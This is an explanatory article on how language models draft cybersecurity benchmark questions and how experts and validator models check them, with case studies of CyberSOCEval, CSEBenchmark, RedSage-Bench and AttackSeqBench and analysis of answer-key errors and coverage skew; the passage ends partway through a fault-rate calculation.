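# Security benchmarks drafted by language models and reviewed by experts: pipelines, quality gates and remaining errors

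## What a security question benchmark is and why models draft the questions

A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to measure what it knows. Cybersecurity has many such benchmarks, on subjects from password storage to the habits of particular hacking groups. Developers use the scores to compare models and to support claims that a new one is better. Since 2023, language models have drafted the questions for many of these benchmarks. People, usually with security training, then check some or all of the drafts, fix the flawed ones where they can, and delete those they can't fix.

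A typical question looks like this one:

> An attacker copies a website's password database. Which measure best keeps the attacker from learning the passwords?
>
> A. The site encrypts all traffic between browser and server.
> B. The site stores each password only as a salted hash from a deliberately slow function.
> C. The site locks an account after five failed logins.
> D. The site asks for a one-time code from the user's phone at login.

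The answer key, the option that the benchmark counts as correct, is B. A salted hash is a one-way scramble with a random value mixed in, and a slow function makes each guess take the thief longer. The other three options are distractors, which are wrong but plausible answers. They are real defences, but against other attacks (eavesdropping, guessing at the login page, and logging in with a password the attacker already has).

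To score a model, a program shows it the question, extracts the chosen letter from the reply and compares it with the key. The score is the share of questions where the two match, and blind guessing among four options earns about 25%. The accuracy of the score therefore depends on the key being the only defensible answer. Suppose option D instead had the site encrypt the database with a secret stored on separate hardware. A competent specialist could then defend two answers, and the benchmark would mark some good reasoning as wrong.

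### The reference systems behind the questions

Many security questions are more specific than this one and draw on a few public reference works. Threat intelligence is the collected reporting on attackers, their tools and their methods, which companies and governments use to prepare defences. ATT&CK, a catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, gives each known attack technique an identifier, such as T1123 for secretly recording audio. A CVE number identifies a single known vulnerability, such as CVE-2018-15506 for a flaw in one version of a program named BubbleUPnP. CWE classifies the underlying type of weakness, which for the BubbleUPnP flaw is CWE-611, the careless handling of external references in XML files. CVSS rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10 based on eight judgements, such as whether an attacker can strike over a network and whether the attacker first needs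 an account.

Benchmark authors build questions from these systems, which sometimes already contain the answers. For *CTIBench*, Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 vulnerability descriptions from the US National Vulnerability Database and asked models to name the matching CWE entry. The database already records each match, so nobody had to draft the answers. But no database holds the wording of a multiple-choice question or its three believable wrong options, so Alam and colleagues used GPT-4o to draft those questions.

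### Recall questions and questions that come with a document

The password question tests recall, because the model must answer from what it learned in training, as in a closed-book exam. Many security benchmarks rely on such questions. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight security benchmarks and had four language models classify a sample of 2,155 questions as knowledge or analysis by majority vote. Knowledge questions made up more than 95% of four benchmarks: CyberMetric, RedSage-Bench, SecBench and the computer-security part of MMLU, a general exam for language models.

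Other benchmarks include a document with each question. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, gives models logs of malicious programs run in a sandbox (an isolated test computer), along with questions about them. The logs are often near or beyond the 128,000 tokens (word pieces) that several of the tested models could take in at once. A second part has questions on 45 threat intelligence reports. Several options can be correct, and a model gets credit only if it selects all of them and nothing else, so random guessing would score 0.63% on the logs and 1.7% on the reports. The models tested in 2025 scored roughly 23–34% on the logs and 43–53% on the reports.

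CTIBench contains both kinds. It has 2,500 multiple-choice questions and also tasks that supply a text, including 50 threat reports in which Alam and colleagues blanked out the attacker's name and asked the model to supply it. In a small experiment, they told models to reason before answering the multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's score rose only from 71.0% to 71.8%, GPT-3.5's rose by five points, and the small Llama 3 8B's fell by more than five. They suggest that these questions depend mostly on memory, which reasoning does little to help. This is a hypothesis about five models from 2024, but it fits what one would expect from a closed-book exam.

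The two kinds of question also require different work from a reviewer. A recall question has to make sense without its source text, and the reviewer must know the fact or look it up. For a log question, the reviewer has all the evidence but must read the log.

### Why authors use a generator model

The most obvious reason to have models draft the questions is that they are cheap. In *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built CSEBenchmark to cover 345 points of knowledge that a security expert should have. They used GPT-4-Turbo as the generator model, which drafts the questions, and paid $234.50 for 11,468 distinct questions, about two cents each. People then spent 672 hours reviewing the drafts and another 100 hours correcting them, about four minutes per question in total.

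| CSEBenchmark | Total | Per distinct draft |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the questions | $234.5 | about 2 cents |
| Human review | 672 hours | about 3.5 minutes |
| Human correction | 100 hours | about half a minute |

Wang and colleagues don't give the reviewers' wage, but reviewing the questions would cost the same as drafting them only if the reviewers earned about 30 cents an hour. Even running the finished exam on twelve models cost $2,140, nine times as much as drafting it.

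The $234.5 makes the method look somewhat cheaper than it is, because it leaves out the work of finding source material by hand for each of the 345 points, cleaning it up and writing sample questions for the model to imitate. The comparison also leaves out how many hours experts would need to write 11,000 comparable questions from scratch. The saving is probably still large, since few people could write a sound question with three good distractors in the four minutes that review and correction took.

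Some large exams have been built without a generator model. For *SecBench*, Jing, Tang and colleagues (2024) collected 10,551 multiple-choice questions from open sources, then held a public question-design contest to get more. They reported a total of 47,910 questions, though Berriche and colleagues found only 3,000 of them in the public release. Such a contest needs an organiser who can reach many people, and enough people willing to take part.

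Authors want volume because a short exam cannot separate models of similar ability. Deason and colleagues made this one of their three design criteria: enough questions to detect moderate differences reliably. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the exam has $n$ independent questions, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points and could easily fall anywhere from 72% to 88%. With 10,000 questions, the standard error drops to 0.4 points and the range narrows to about 79–81%. That is enough to clearly distinguish two models four points apart, which 100 questions cannot do.

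Adding questions does not lower the rate of wrong answer keys. If a generator model gets one key in twenty wrong, a larger exam gives a more precise score, but the wrong keys still distort it. This is why experts spend hours reviewing the drafts. In CSEBenchmark, the reviewers found a defect in about 15% of them.

### The common sequence of steps

The projects differ in detail, but their work fits one sequence:

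1. Source: the authors choose the material to draft from, which may be a textbook, a standard, a malware log or a threat report. The document behind a given question is its source report.
2. Draft: the generator model turns the source report into questions, each with its options and a key.
3. Automatic check: software removes duplicates and malformed drafts. Often a validator model, which may be the generator model in a second role, also accepts, rejects or rewrites them.
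4. Expert review: specialists read the surviving questions, then correct or delete the bad ones. In blind answering, the reviewer answers without seeing the key, so that the key cannot steer the reviewer's judgement.
5. Threshold: the authors decide whether the fault rate, the share of questions with a defect, is low enough. If not, they change the instructions to the model and go back to drafting.
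6. Release: the authors publish the questions, usually with a program for scoring the answers.
7. Correction: users report faults and the authors, if they are still maintaining the benchmark, repair them.

CyberSOCEval comes closest to the full sequence. Deason and colleagues repeated the cycle of drafting, validation and human review several times, adjusting the process each time until the output met their quality target. After release, security staff at Microsoft reported a bug in the malware benchmark's code, and the authors corrected it and updated their results in October 2025. Other teams skip or reduce steps. CSEBenchmark's automatic check only removed near-duplicates, and Alam and colleagues describe no automatic check between GPT-4o's drafts and the human annotators. The last step, correction after release, matters because errors remain in published benchmarks. Berriche and colleagues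 ran an automated checker on suspicious questions in benchmarks already in use, and it confirmed 238 wrong answer keys.

### A short history, 2023 to 2026

The early examples were small or had little human review. In December 2023, *SecQA* (Liu, 2023) used GPT-4 to produce 242 questions from a single computer security textbook. The questions were easy, and even GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the weaker of OpenAI's two main models, answered 98–99% correctly. SecEval appeared the same month with more than 2,000 questions, which GPT-4 wrote from textbooks, official documentation and industry standards and also filtered.

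Benchmarks grew larger the next year. For *CyberMetric*, Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 draft 11,000 questions from more than 100,000 pages and kept 10,000 of the questions. Experts spent over 30 hours on a first screening and over 200 more on the questions that other models had flagged as possibly faulty. CTIBench followed in June 2024 and covered only threat intelligence.

In 2025, CSEBenchmark and CyberSOCEval both had a human expert review every question. By then, benchmark developers had also begun to shift from OpenAI's models to ones that anyone can download for generating questions. Deason and colleagues say they used only Meta's Llama models to comply with other companies' terms of use. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026), which mainly presents a security model, also introduces the largest of these benchmarks. Its RedSage-Bench has 30,000 multiple-choice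 questions, of which people checked only a sample, and 240 open-ended ones.

| Benchmark | Described by | Questions | Who drafted | Who reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecQA (2023) | Liu | 242 | GPT-4, in two customised versions | "Researchers", with no number or qualifications |
| SecEval (2023) | its developers | 2,189 | GPT-4 | GPT-4; no human review described |
| CyberMetric (2024) | Tihanyi and colleagues | 10,000 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Several models, then experts on flagged questions; full expert validation only for subsets of 80 and 500 |
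| CTIBench, multiple-choice part (2024) | Alam and colleagues | 2,500 | GPT-4o, plus a few dozen questions collected by hand | Human annotators with access to the sources; qualifications not given |
| CSEBenchmark (2025) | Wang and colleagues | 11,050 | GPT-4-Turbo | Annotators with security expertise answered every question; a senior expert settled mismatches with the key |
| CyberSOCEval (2025) | Deason and colleagues | 609 on malware, 588 on threat reports | Llama 3.2 90B and Llama 4 Maverick, plus a few questions written by hand | Validator model, then security experts on every question |
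| RedSage-Bench (2026) | Suryanto and colleagues | 30,000 multiple-choice, 240 open-ended | Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B | The same two models; people audited samples and verified all 240 open-ended questions |

"Human-validated" can mean that a qualified person answered the question independently, or that someone looked at a sample and was satisfied. Papers are often vague about the reviewers' qualifications too. Tihanyi and colleagues are the most specific, reporting that the panel that verified the 500-question set had at least ten years' experience and recognised professional certificates. However, their overview marks all 10,000 questions as verified, while in the text they describe only the two small sets as fully validated. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025), on a security model from Cisco, uses the 500-question set because the larger sets lack that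 additional human validation.

Benchmarks also stay in use long after newer models have surpassed the ones that drafted their questions. *MiST* (2026), a paper on training language models for security work, still reports results on CTIBench's multiple-choice questions, and Berriche and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same set. If GPT-4o produced a wrong answer key in 2024 and an annotator missed the error, a much stronger model can still be marked wrong for a correct answer two years later.

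## From source report to draft question

A generator model drafts questions from a prompt that combines source material with instructions, and both vary between benchmarks. The source material may be a whole threat report, a chapter of a manual, or only a list of facts that a model extracted earlier. Some instructions require an answer that the source supports directly, while others rule out any answer that the source states. These choices affect how hard the questions are, how easily a reviewer can check the answer keys, and which parts of cybersecurity the benchmark covers.

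### Drafting from malware logs

Deason and colleagues printed their prompts and an abridged version of their code, so readers can follow the drafting of CyberSOCEval in detail. For the 609 malware questions, they began with public samples of malware common in attacks on businesses running Windows. The samples include ransomware, programs that steal passwords, the remote-control tool Remcos, and two kinds of program that blind or disable security software. CrowdStrike's sandbox ran each sample on Windows 7 and logged the processes it started, the files it left behind and the known signatures it matched.

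The drafting then goes as follows:

1. A script trims the log, removing empty fields and filtering others.
2. The script goes through a list of eight security topics. For each one, a model decides whether the log contains anything relevant.
3. For most topics, the script adds a tip: the list of Windows functions that the malware called.
4. Llama 3.2 90B receives the log, the topic's definition, and examples of good and bad questions. The prompt casts it as a security analyst with more than 15 years' experience and tells it to write a hard question for job candidates, with around six options. Several options can be correct, and the model must derive them from the log and explain them.
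5. The script rejects a draft if it has too many options, overlong options or no correct option. It tries up to three times and then gives up on that topic.

The printed code is probably not the exact version used for the published questions. It rejects questions with more than eight options, but the paper's random-guessing score is based on nine.

The trimming in the first step limits what the questions can be about, because the generator model cannot ask about a field it never saw. This may help explain a later result. When Deason and colleagues gave the tested models an abridged log instead of the full one, most scored only a couple of percentage points lower, and no difference was statistically significant. They infer that models mainly use a subset of the log. But if the generator model also worked from a subset, the questions may simply not require the rest. (The two filters need not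 have removed the same fields, so this is only a possibility.)

Another risk of supplying a topic along with the log is that the model writes about the topic and hardly uses the log. This happens in the paper's shortened, made-up example, where one question asks which Windows function best indicates process injection, a trick that hides malicious code inside another program. A specialist would choose CreateRemoteThread without opening the log. The real questions may be better, but supplying both a topic and a log doesn't guarantee that answering requires both.

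### Drafting from threat reports

The other 588 questions come from 45 threat reports by CrowdStrike and US government bodies, including the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency. The authors selected reports that had at least medium technical depth and covered a range of attackers and methods. They generated most of the questions with Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.2 90B, using two procedures, and wrote a few by hand.

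One procedure drafts questions by category, starting from a hand-written list that includes the phases of the Cyber Kill Chain, a standard way of dividing an attack into stages. A language model expands the list to suit the report. For each category, the script then sends the model the full text of the report and requests one question with four to six options, along with the written reasoning that leads to the answer key. A report therefore yields roughly one draft per category, even for categories it barely covers. The malware code checks relevance before drafting, while the category code leaves that check to a validator model afterwards.

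The other procedure works from relationships:

1. The script splits the report into pages and sends them to the model one at a time. The model extracts chains of the form "A → relationship → B → relationship → C", which link attackers, malware, tools, techniques and victims.
2. The script collects the chains from all pages in one list.
3. It sends the model up to 300 chains at a time, together with an example, and requests six questions. Each must have exactly five options and connect facts across three or more links.

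In the printed code, only the first step uses the full report. The models that draft and validate the questions see only the chains, so if the extraction links a piece of malware to the wrong vulnerability, neither model has the text that would reveal the mistake. Extracting from one page at a time makes such mistakes more likely, because a sentence on page 6 about what "the loader" did next may depend on a name that appears only on page 2. Experts reviewed every question afterwards, but they could catch this kind of error only by going back to the report.

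### One chain worked into a question

An invented case shows how this goes. Suppose a report describes a group named Slate Wren, whose malware Tinpot breaks into hospitals through a flaw in a file-transfer server named FerryDrop. The model might extract two chains:

> Slate Wren → uses → Tinpot → exploits → upload flaw in FerryDrop → exposes → hospital billing files
>
> Tinpot → creates → scheduled task "FerrySync" → restarts → Tinpot after every reboot

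From these, it could draft the following question:

> A hospital finds that Slate Wren broke into its FerryDrop server last week. It has since installed the patch for the upload flaw. What should it do next? Pick all that apply.
>
> A. Look for a scheduled task named FerrySync on the server.
> B. Return the server to normal use, because the patch has closed the way in.
> C. Find out which billing files left the server before the patch.
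> D. Reset the passwords of everyone who logged in to the server.
> E. Warn staff about Slate Wren's phishing emails.

The correct answers are A and C. Choosing A requires connecting the group to Tinpot and Tinpot to the scheduled task, and knowing that a patch does not remove malware that is already running. The same reasoning rules out B. C follows from the end of the first chain, and E is wrong because the group came in through the server, not by email.

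The problem is option D, which the generator model leaves out of the key because neither chain mentions passwords. Many incident responders would reset them anyway, since an intruder who controls a server can often capture the passwords people type into it. A model that answers A, C and D has arguably given the best advice, but it gets no credit under CyberSOCEval's all-or-nothing scoring.

An easier question, "Which malware exploits the upload flaw in FerryDrop?", would avoid the dispute. A reviewer could confirm the answer key in seconds, but any model that can search a text could answer it.

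### Drafting from a list of topics

CyberSOCEval starts with documents and derives questions from them. For CSEBenchmark, Wang and colleagues started with a list of what an expert should know, then looked for a text on each item. They built the list from three online roadmaps, which are study guides for people entering the field. Its 345 knowledge points fall into seven areas, from operating systems to cloud services. Two practitioners labelled each point as factual (to memorise), conceptual (to understand) or procedural (to practise), and a more experienced expert settled their disagreements. This gave 121 factual, 136 conceptual and 88 procedural points.

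The type of source depended on each point's label. The team used short roadmap descriptions or wiki entries for factual points, textbooks or reputable websites for conceptual points, and official documentation or tutorials for procedural points. They manually selected one English text per point, converted it to plain formatted text and restored its chapter headings.

Wang and colleagues needed the headings because long texts do not fit into the model's input. The usual solution, which CyberMetric uses, is to cut the text after a fixed number of tokens, but this can separate a command from the paragraph that explains it. Wang and colleagues cut at chapter boundaries instead. GPT-4-Turbo first lists the topics in a section and then writes five questions on each. The prompt defines the type of knowledge, includes eight human-written example questions of that type, and instructs the model to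 avoid the other two types. The model takes the correct answer from the text and invents three distractors.

To check whether the model kept to its sources, experts searched the texts for the passages behind 500 random questions. For each one, they found a passage that contained all the key concepts. This is good evidence that the model did not write questions from memory alone, but it does not show that each passage supports the answer.

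When a question is drafted from a single text, that text determines what counts as correct. One published question asks which additional measure "is recommended" for a system that uses local authentication, where the system checks passwords itself. The marked answer is SSL, an encryption protocol for network connections, and the distractors include centralised user management. Models often changed their answer when the options were reordered, which Wang and colleagues interpret as shaky knowledge. But the question omits who recommends the measure, and an administrator could reasonably prefer central management. The source text presumably recommended SSL, but models have to answer without access to it.

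Suryanto and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of dependence through the prompt. For RedSage-Bench, the generator models drafted questions from 28,637 documents, including ATT&CK pages, hacking tutorials and manuals for command-line tools. The prompt forbids references to the source and requires each question to name its subject in full. It also excludes details that change over time, such as version numbers and modification dates. The model writes as many questions per topic as the material justifies, and explains why each key is right and the distractors are wrong.

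The pipeline for the 240 open-ended questions adds a planning step. One prompt has the model propose different ways to test someone on a document, such as interpreting a log or classifying an attack, and a second prompt turns each proposal into a question with a reference answer. If the document does not support a sound answer, the model can report this instead of writing a question. The published prompts for CyberSOCEval do not include this option. Its chain validator has instructions to write a completely new question when it can't validate the old one.

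### Harder questions and less checkable keys

CyberSOCEval's three prompts conflict on where the answer should come from. The malware prompt requires the model to derive the answer from the log. The category prompt requires an answer that is "not explicitly stated in the report" and takes several steps of reasoning. The chain prompt goes furthest, requiring questions that can't be answered from the chains alone or from security expertise alone. These questions should also test "judgment calls" about priorities and methods.

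The tested model is given the report, so a question whose answer is stated there would mostly measure its ability to find a sentence. Security analysts' work also requires judgement. Deason and colleagues state that they aimed to test security reasoning beyond basic reading comprehension.

But the same instruction makes the key harder to verify. A reviewer can confirm a stated answer by finding the sentence in the source, but for an inferred answer they have to check the underlying facts, decide whether the conclusion follows, and make sure no other option is equally defensible. For a judgement call, that last check may be inconclusive, as with the passwords at the hospital.

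Questions with several correct options add to the difficulty, and they make up 387 of the 588 threat-report questions. A reviewer of such a question has to settle every option separately. Suppose a second expert would agree with the generator model on any single option 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that they agree on the whole key of a five-option question is then

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77.$$

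With nine options, it falls to 63%. The 95% is an assumption, and real disagreements are not independent, but small doubts about each option can still add up to a large doubt about the key. The chain validator's instructions make this worse by allowing questions to have several valid approaches, although the scoring program accepts only one set of letters.

Deason and colleagues also wanted to include a task in which models extract entities and relationships from a report, but left it out for now, partly because the correct extraction was too subjective. The chain procedure starts from much the same kind of extraction, done by a model. The benchmark's scores don't show how much this matters, because when the best models get around half of the threat-report questions right, some of the lost points may come from hard questions and some from disputable answer keys.

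| Procedure | What the generator model sees | Where the answer should come from |
|---|---|---|
| CyberSOCEval, malware | Trimmed log and a topic | Derived from the log |
| CyberSOCEval, categories | Full text of a report and a category | Inferred from the report, never stated in it |
| CyberSOCEval, chains | Extracted chains only | Chains combined with expert judgement |
| CSEBenchmark | One section of a chosen text | Taken from the text |
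| RedSage-Bench, multiple-choice | Part of a document | Stable facts in the document |

RedSage-Bench is at the other extreme. One of its published examples asks which command-line option specifies the input dictionary file for a tool named genkeys (the keyed answer is -r). Anyone with the manual can check this at once, but the question seems to measure only memorisation of the manual, which a working analyst would open.

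### Removing the answer from view

A question can require inference and still have an answer that a reviewer can look up. *AttackSeqBench* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the generator model start from an answer in the source and write a question that leaves that answer out. The benchmark tests whether models understand the order of events in an attack. It uses the three levels of ATT&CK: tactics are an attacker's goals, such as staying on a machine after a restart; techniques are the methods for reaching them; and procedures are the specific things an attacker did.

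One benchmark was built from 408 threat reports from security companies. A tool based on a language model extracted the tactics, techniques and procedures from each report and wrote an outline that summarized each tactic in order. Outlines with fewer than two tactics were dropped. GPT-4o then received an outline and the answer, such as the tactic "Execution", and wrote a question with that answer. The prompt excluded everything the attacker did under that tactic, and the model was instructed to describe the steps before or after it.

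One example in the prompt concerns a hacking group named Ke3chang, which got in through stolen VPN accounts and later added a registry entry that starts its malware at every login. The question asks which tactic most likely came in between. The answer is Execution, meaning that the group ran its commands. The outline has to support this answer so that a reviewer can look it up. The answer must also be deducible without the paragraph about it, so that the model under test has to work it out.

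GPT-4o doesn't choose the distractors here. For a question about a tactic, a rule takes one neighbouring tactic from the same attack and two at random from ATT&CK. For a question about a technique, the rule picks:

- one with the same goal that the attack did not use;
- one that the attack did use, but for another goal;
- one from a tactic that does not appear in the attack.

The third kind of question has a yes-or-no answer. GPT-4o first writes questions whose answer is "yes". It then changes some of them so that the answer is "no", either by altering the order of events ("before" becomes "only after") or by inserting a procedure that the report doesn't support. The finished benchmark has 1,697 questions on tactics, 1,917 on techniques and 2,635 on procedures.

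This makes it easier to trace an answer key, but the key can still be wrong because it depends on what a model extracted. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists would reconstruct the same attack in different ways. In addition, the outline follows the order of ATT&CK's tactics, which may differ from the order of events. If an attacker stole data first and secured lasting access later, the key to a question about which step came first could match ATT&CK's order but contradict the actual timeline.

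One case from their error analysis shows how close a wrong answer can be to the right one. The question asks which technique most likely helped a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) to run after the attacker had checked for antivirus software. The keyed answer is "Shared Modules". GPT-4o chose it in one run but chose "Hijack Execution Flow" in another, because the report mentions a trick in which a legitimate program loads a malicious library. Ma and colleagues count this as an error because ATT&CK does not list that technique under the tactic Execution. The question's wording only hints at this restriction, so a specialist might well defend GPT-4o's answer, although the trick it cited had started a different program rather than the backdoor.

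The human results leave the same uncertainty. Three cybersecurity experts answered a sample of 35 questions from each part of the benchmark. Their answers matched the key on 51% of the tactic questions, 71% of the technique questions and 64% of the yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would average 50%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the questions are challenging but possible to work out, and the experts rated them highly for answerability. But the scores would also look similar if a fair number of the keys were debatable.

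### How drafting skews coverage

Drafting also determines how many questions each subject gets, often unintentionally. CSEBenchmark has five questions per topic, and longer texts cover more topics, so they produce more questions. Twelve of the 345 knowledge points, six on the web and six on programming, have such long tutorials that they supply 4,738 of the 11,050 questions, or 43%. These 12 points, which include Python and the database query language SQL, average about 395 questions each, compared with about 19 for the others.

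The imbalance is just as clear when the questions are grouped by type of knowledge:

| CSEBenchmark | Knowledge points | Source text, in tokens | Questions | Questions per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 121 | about 80,000 | 660 | 5 |
| Conceptual | 136 | about 1.9 million | 2,386 | 18 |
| Procedural | 88 | about 6.3 million | 8,004 | 91 |

The source for a typical factual point is so short that GPT-4-Turbo found only one topic in it. Procedural points make up only a quarter of the list but produced 72% of the questions.

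Wang and colleagues acknowledge the skew and attribute it to the roadmaps and the length of the texts. The skew has a large effect on their main result. GPT-4o scored about 95% on factual and conceptual questions and 82% on procedural ones. Because procedural questions dominate, its overall score was 85.4%, and they conclude that the best models cover only that share of what an expert needs to know. If the three types counted in proportion to their knowledge points, GPT-4o would score about 91.5%, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, would rise from 53% to 70%. The top four models would keep their order, so the skew matters less for choosing among them than for judging how close they are to an expert. Neither weighting is obviously right, because an expert may well need to know more about Python than about a minor fact, but nobody chose the current ratio of 70 to 1.

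A different generator model would probably not have changed this. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo and three other models extract the topics for three of the 345 knowledge points, and found that all four produced similar topics. The test is small, but it suggests that the choice of text matters more than the choice of model.

Authors can correct such imbalances with quotas. Suryanto and colleagues drafted more questions than they needed, then sampled 10,000 each on knowledge, skills and tools. Within the tools category, 5,000 questions come from 1,023 documents about Kali Linux, a system for security testing, and 5,000 come from 12,943 documents about general command-line programs. Without the quota, the general programs would probably have supplied most of the tools questions. But a quota can only balance the categories that exist. The skills material consists entirely of offensive techniques,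 so the benchmark has 10,000 questions on attacking systems and no matching set on defending them.

A "skills" label also doesn't mean that a question tests a skill. RedSage-Bench is one of the four benchmarks in which Berriche and colleagues classed more than 95% of the questions as recall. If their sample is representative, fewer than 1,500 of RedSage-Bench's 30,000 questions require analysis, although 20,000 are labelled as skills or tools. Most of those 20,000 must ask for facts about a skill, such as why attackers use a certain database command. This is unsurprising, because the prompt calls for closed-book questions about stable facts.

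The classification is an estimate, since it comes from four language models that the audit also tested. They agreed fairly well (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). Generator models don't account for all of the recall questions, because two of the four benchmarks, SecBench and the security part of MMLU, did not rely on them. Authors can get mostly analysis questions by choosing other tasks. In AthenaBench, a threat-intelligence benchmark, more than 95% of the questions required analysis, and many of the tasks have the model work from a description of a vulnerability or an attack.

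The source reports determine the mix of tactics in AttackSeqBench. The most common are controlling infected machines remotely, avoiding detection and running malicious code, which all belong to the middle of an attack. Reconnaissance and data theft, which come near the beginning and end, are much rarer. This may be partly because security companies can describe what they find on a victim's machines more easily than what the attacker did beforehand.

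CyberSOCEval's questions also lean towards text. The tested models receive each threat report as page images, but the drafting code gave the generator models only extracted text, so they couldn't ask about diagrams. Deason and colleagues accept that the questions lean this way, and they found that models scored 5 to 10 percentage points higher when they received the text instead of the images. That difference alone wouldn't prove the bias, since models may just be worse at reading text from a picture, so the drafting code is better evidence.

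The few handwritten questions show what the automated procedures miss. One depends on a screenshot of a tweet with malicious QR codes, which reveals how the attackers reached their victims. All six tested models answered it correctly from the page images, but only one did from the text alone. Given both, three models got it wrong, perhaps because they relied too much on the text. This is a single question, but the automated procedures could hardly have produced it.

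Finally, 588 questions from 45 reports contain less independent information than 588 questions from as many sources. There are about 13 questions per report, and a model that misunderstands a report may get several of them wrong together. If $m$ is the number of questions per report and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on the same report, the benchmark is only as precise as one with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

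independent questions. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, the 588 questions are worth about 266. Drafting more questions from the same reports would add little, whereas new reports would improve both the precision and the coverage.

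## Automatic checks before expert review

Because a draft costs about two cents, software can discard many questions before expert review, even good ones, if this spares the experts enough bad ones. Format rules and duplicate removal cost almost nothing. A validator model is more expensive because it usually has to read the source report again, and a full malware log in CyberSOCEval can exceed 100,000 tokens. Trial runs, in which models attempt the questions without the source, require several models and someone to interpret the results.

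### Format rules and duplicates

A format rule is a check that a short program can make without understanding the question. The program confirms that the draft has the right number of options, that no two options are identical, and that the key is one of them. CyberSOCEval's malware script discards drafts that break its rules and tries again. Its category script has the model reformat the draft instead, which gives the model another chance to alter the wording. (The printed version allows one retry and then reports failure "after 5 tries", because it has a condition where it needs a loop. At worst, this loses a few drafts.)

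Rule-based checks catch only a small part of the faults in model-drafted questions. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) lists twelve kinds of fault in questions drafted for data science courses. A program can easily find duplicated options, but finding ambiguous answers or invented concepts requires some knowledge of the subject.

Repeated questions are also hard to find when the wording differs. Wang and colleagues looked for them in CSEBenchmark with text embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

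$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the embedding vectors of two texts point in the same direction and close to 0 for most unrelated texts. When two questions scored above 0.85, Wang and colleagues kept only the earlier one, which reduced 11,743 drafts to 11,468. Checking every pair of drafts would take about 69 million comparisons, which a computer can do easily but a reviewer could not.

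Lowering the similarity cut-off removes more repeats but also deletes more distinct questions. For example, "Which port does SSH use by default?" and "What is the default port for SSH?" are the same question, while "Which port does HTTPS use by default?" is a different one whose vector would probably be close to theirs. Wang and colleagues tested the 0.85 cut-off experimentally, yet reviewers still found 14 duplicates afterwards. There may be more, since a reviewer can only notice a repeat by remembering one question among thousands.

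When two drafts are nearly identical, keeping only the earlier one can hide an error. If their answer keys differ, at least one key is probably wrong, and an expert should see both drafts.

### Validators that reject and validators that rewrite

CyberSOCEval drafts questions from threat reports in two ways, each with its own validator. The category validator receives the full report and the draft, and returns "keep" or "reject" with a reason and a confidence score from 1 to 100. It should reject a draft if the question is irrelevant, if the keyed answer is wrong, or if the report states the answer directly. The script saves only drafts marked "keep" and does not use the confidence score.

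However, the printed code would not do this. It fills in the validator's prompt and stores it as `validator_prompt`, but then sends the model `prompt`, which still holds the instructions for drafting or reformatting a question. The model would reply with a question instead of a verdict, and the script would probably stop with an error when it looked for the verdict. The listing is abridged and may not be the code that Deason and colleagues ran, so the published questions may still have been validated. The malware listing never calls a validator, although the paper describes one that discards invalid drafts.

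The chain validator, which works only from the extracted chains, returns each draft unchanged, improves it or replaces it with a new question, but never rejects one outright. The script saves the result without another check, so rewritten questions go unchecked. The validator's prompt lists four common problems to fix, all of them about questions that are too easy or require too little judgement, and the list doesn't include wrong answer keys. Making a sound question harder can easily make a second option defensible, and in this procedure only the experts could notice that.

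RedSage-Bench depends more on its validators, because people checked only samples of its multiple-choice questions. Suryanto and colleagues used two stages:

1. The model goes through a checklist of eight points, including a self-contained question, exactly four options, a single correct answer, plausible distractors and consistency with the source document. A draft has to pass all eight.
2. The model scores each remaining draft from 0 to 10 for clarity, correctness and value as a test question. Only drafts that score above 8 stay in the pool for the final sample.

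In both stages the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which Suryanto and colleagues found made its judgements more precise. They revised the prompts until the verdicts on samples matched their own criteria. They say random audits confirmed the quality of the final questions, but give no error rate.

At least one plain error passed both stages. Berriche and colleagues print a question that asks for the total length of an IP packet, a unit of data sent over the internet, with a 20-byte header and a 32-byte payload. The correct answer, 52 bytes, is among the options, but the answer key lists 60. That number may come from a text about ping, a tool for testing connections. On Windows, ping sends 32 bytes of data by default and adds its own 8-byte header, which brings the packet to 60 bytes. If so, the answer was right in the source and became wrong when the question omitted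 the extra header. A validator that compares the draft with its source could then miss the error, although it can be found from the question alone by adding 20 and 32.

### How many faults get through

The benefit of a validator that only keeps or rejects depends on the share of faulty drafts it catches and the share of good drafts it wrongly rejects. Suppose there are 1,000 drafts and 150 are faulty, which is about the rate that reviewers found in CSEBenchmark. The validator catches 60% of the faulty drafts and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones:

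| | Drafts | Rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 850 | 85 | 765 |
| Faulty | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 175 | 825 |

The fault rate falls from 15% to 60/825, or 7.3%. In general, if $f$ is the fault rate before the check, $c$ the share of faults caught and $r$ the share of good drafts rejected, the fault rate afterwards is

$$\frac{f(1-c)}{f(1-c)+(1-f)(1-r)}.$$

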